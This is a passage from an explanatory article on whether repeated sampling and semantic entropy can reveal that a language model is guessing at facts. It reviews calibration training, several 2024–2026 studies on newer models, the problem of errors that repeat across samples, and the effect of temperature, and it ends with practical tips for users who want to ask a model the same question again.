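Cacioli also found that training needs examples of low confidence. He trained Gemma 3 4B to state the share of its ten sampled answers that were right. At first he included only questions on which its most common answer was correct, and its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, because nearly all the training examples had high confidence. When he included the other questions too, it rose to 0.77. The model then stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. However, its accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57% to 50%.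 Cacioli presents this second experiment as exploratory, because it was not part of his registered plan.

It is uncertain how well such training carries over to unfamiliar topics. Cacioli's model improved only modestly on MMLU, which it was not trained on, from an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.62. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in 2022 when they trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, the model was well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its AUROC on school mathematics problems was 0.62. Training on more kinds of task raised the mathematics AUROC to 0.75, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

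A question about the organ builder's birth year would be new but of a familiar kind, so the good result on new trivia may be the more relevant one. But that result is an average over questions chosen by trivia enthusiasts, few of which concern people who appear in a single parish history. The 16 tests of CalibSFT measure reasoning, not recall of rare facts, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would state 24% confidence in its answer about the organ builder or still state 90%.

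## Can repeated sampling reveal that a model is guessing?

The random draw that many people blame for wrong answers can also help a user catch them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Any one of these dates could pass for something the model had learned, but together they suggest that it was picking dates almost at random. A model that gave all 365 dates equal probability would produce three different ones more than 99% of the time.

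The same test works when a model has partly learned a fact. The chance that two independent answers agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. For the organ builder's birth year at T = 1, that is about 11%: 0.24² + 0.18² + 0.14² for the three most likely years, plus 0.01² for each of the 44 others. For the famous composer, it is 92%. A user who asks twice will usually get two different years for the organ builder and the same year twice for the composer.

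### Measuring disagreement

Two answers can differ in wording and still give the same year, so a program that compares them has to compare their meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this in three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question ten times at T = 1.
2. **Group by meaning.** A second language model compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "1871" and "He was born in 1871" go together, while 1871 and 1868 do not.
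3. **Compute the entropy.** If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over all the groups.

Suppose four of ten answers give 1871, three give 1868, two give 1874 and one gives 1880. The four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. That is about the uncertainty of 3.6 equally common answers. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0 if they are all identical to 2.30 if they are all different. Without the second step, ten different wordings of "1871" would also score 2.30.

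The main version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. The version above only counts answers, so it works even when a provider hides those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

They tested the method on trivia, biology, general knowledge and arithmetic questions with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.69, and so did a classifier that used the model's internal state. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

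Another of their tests is more relevant to rare facts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online, and took 150 factual claims from the results. A language model turned each claim into questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They used questions instead of having GPT-4 rewrite each biography because one version might describe a person's family and the next their career. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

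*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes an earlier method, SelfCheckGPT (2023), which samples several more responses and measures how well they support the original one. SelfCheckGPT's developers found that this could work better than using token probabilities.

### Results on newer models

Detection has been much weaker in recent tests. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question on most of their seven sets of tasks, using three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.62. Detection was weak mainly because the models often repeated their errors. Depending on the task, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination had all their sampled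 answers in a single group, so their entropy was zero.

Some of this may come from how the answers were grouped. Farquhar and colleagues checked whether answers implied each other, but Pawar and colleagues compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In one of Pawar and colleagues' examples, the right answer was December 15, 2022, and the model answered December 15, 2021. A one-digit change may hardly alter an embedding, so a program could put two different years in the same group. For birth years, that would hide the disagreement a user needs to see.

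Pawar and colleagues also used the token probabilities of the ten answers. On about 200 finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of short, exact facts, semantic entropy for GPT-5.4 scored 0.51, while a score based on token probabilities reached 0.72. OpenAI's interface returned only the chosen token's probability for this model, so the second score measured how much the average log-probability varied across the ten answers. Repeated sampling was still useful here, but the signal came from the answers' probabilities rather than their wording.

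Their strongest method, a classifier called Stacked, learns from both kinds of signal. It came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons and was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. However, it needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers from the same kind of task. On every set of tasks, the leading method's margin of error also overlapped with another method's.

Post-training may explain why the models repeat themselves. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, a post-trained model gave what counted as the same answer every time. The base version of Qwen3-14B did this on 1% of questions, and the post-trained version did it on 28.5%. This fits the idea that post-training can act like a lower temperature. The rate varied greatly between models, though, and was only 1% for a post-trained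 Mistral model. Liu got the 40% figure by grouping answers by shared word pairs, and grouping them by embeddings raised it to 79%.

Several 2026 experiments got better results by adding other evidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks without using token probabilities. They averaged the share of samples that gave the majority answer and the model's stated confidence in that answer. With two samples, this average was more informative than either signal alone with eight. On humanities questions, for example, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with eight-sample scores of 0.73 for stated confidence and 0.71 for agreement. Going beyond two samples added little.

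Wang and Zhang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* after comparing 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini. No method was best under all conditions, but those that combined several signals did well under most. On its own benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy, 0.58 for methods modelled on SelfCheckGPT, and 0.82 for a detector that combines 31 features.

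When users can't see a model's token probabilities or internal states, one alternative is a separate program that reads a single answer and estimates whether it is right. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained such a program on responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its AUROC on new questions was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the models' stated confidence. Without labels showing which model and benchmark a response came from, the program's AUROC was 0.81, which is probably closer to what an ordinary user could expect.

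Hayes and colleagues report that semantic entropy and similar methods worked on easy questions with short answers but stayed near chance on their hard questions, however many samples they drew. They ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model. For the closed models, they drew the samples from a different model, so the results can't show whether a closed model's own answers agree. Repeated sampling therefore remains largely untested on the newest closed models.

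### The best temperature for detection

A temperature that makes answers more accurate can make guesses harder to detect. The table shows the chance that two answers agree, using the same assumed probabilities as before.

| Temperature | Composer | Organ builder | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 20% | 3% | 17 |
| T = 1 | 92% | 11% | 81 |
| T = 0.5 | 100% | 37% | 63 |
| T = 0.2 | 100% | 62% | 38 |
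| T = 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At low temperatures, the model repeats its guess about the organ builder almost as reliably as a fact it knows. At T = 2, even its answer for the composer's birth year, which it knows, varies. Comparing two sampled answers best distinguishes guessing from knowing at a temperature somewhere in between. The best temperature depends on the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which differ from question to question.

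Pawar and colleagues also found no general rule when they varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures usually produced more varied answers but did not consistently improve detection. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the average AUROC of the Stacked classifiers rose from 0.63 at T = 0.5 to 0.71 at T = 1.2. On ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.70 to 0.46 over the same range. Each set had only about 200 questions, so the individual figures are rough.

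Raising the temperature also does little when one answer has nearly all the probability. In Liu's experiment, the share of questions with only one distinct answer fell from 62% at T = 0.3 to 40% at T = 1, but only to 38% at T = 1.5.

### Errors that repeat, and answers that differ for good reasons

Repeated sampling cannot expose a wrong answer if the model assigns it a very high probability. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced his team's results, Farquhar acknowledged that their method would not catch consistent mistakes. According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), SelfCheckGPT has the same weakness.

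Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of a consistent error, because semantic entropy measures how much the samples vary in meaning.

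As models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families grew larger, they made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. If that trend continued in later models, it would help explain why semantic entropy did so much worse on GPT-5.4 than on the 2024 models.

Tan and colleagues drew their samples at T = 0.5, which makes errors look more consistent than they would at T = 1. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 and the only alternative has 0.1. Fifteen samples would all give the wrong answer 21% of the time at T = 1 and 83% of the time at T = 0.5.

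Repeated sampling can also raise a false alarm, suggesting that a model is guessing when it isn't. Pawar and colleagues give the example of a question about the size of a jury in criminal cases. Juries of 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all correct answers because the number varies by jurisdiction, so a model that gives several of them may know the subject well. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model said in some samples that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998, and in others that it did so on 1 October 1998. The answers agree, but the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely error.

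Repeated sampling also takes more computation, usually 5 to 10 times as much as a single answer, according to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Decoding Memories*. They reused the calculations for opening words that many answers share, and made the less important words vary less. This sped up generation by as much as three times without making detection worse, but it requires control over how the model runs. Yarin Gal, senior author on the semantic entropy paper, called the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, according to the University of Oxford. Reasoning models need even more computation because every sample includes a new round of reasoning.

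### Asking again without access to the settings

Anyone can do a simple version of this test in an ordinary app. Even if the provider has fixed the temperature at 1, sampling is still random, so answers can differ.

Each attempt should be in a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats switched off, because a model that has its previous answer in its context tends to stay consistent with it. The question should be narrow, such as "When was he born?", since two general biographies may differ only in which facts they include. It should not mention the first answer, because reading a claim can make a model rate it as more likely. Del and colleagues' results suggest that it also helps to ask the model each time how confident it is, as a percentage.

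A different model can catch some errors that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Two models are more likely to share a mistake if it comes from a website that both were trained on. If the models search the web, they may agree only because they found the same page.

If three attempts give three different years, no single year has nearly all the model's probability. One of the three years may still be right. For the organ builder, the true year would appear at least once in three answers about 45% of the time, but the user could not tell which answer was correct.

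Three identical answers make a scattered guess unlikely, since the organ builder's question would produce them only about 2% of the time. How likely those answers are to be right depends on the topic. Suppose a user asks about 100 facts. The model knows 60 of them as well as the composer's birth year, guesses at 30 as it does for the organ builder, and is as sure of a wrong answer to the other 10 as it is of the composer's year. About 63 questions will get three identical answers, and about 53 of those answers will be right. On a more obscure topic, the model might know 20 of the facts, guess at 50 and be confidently wrong about 30. About 45 questions would then get three identical answers, of which only about 18 would be right.
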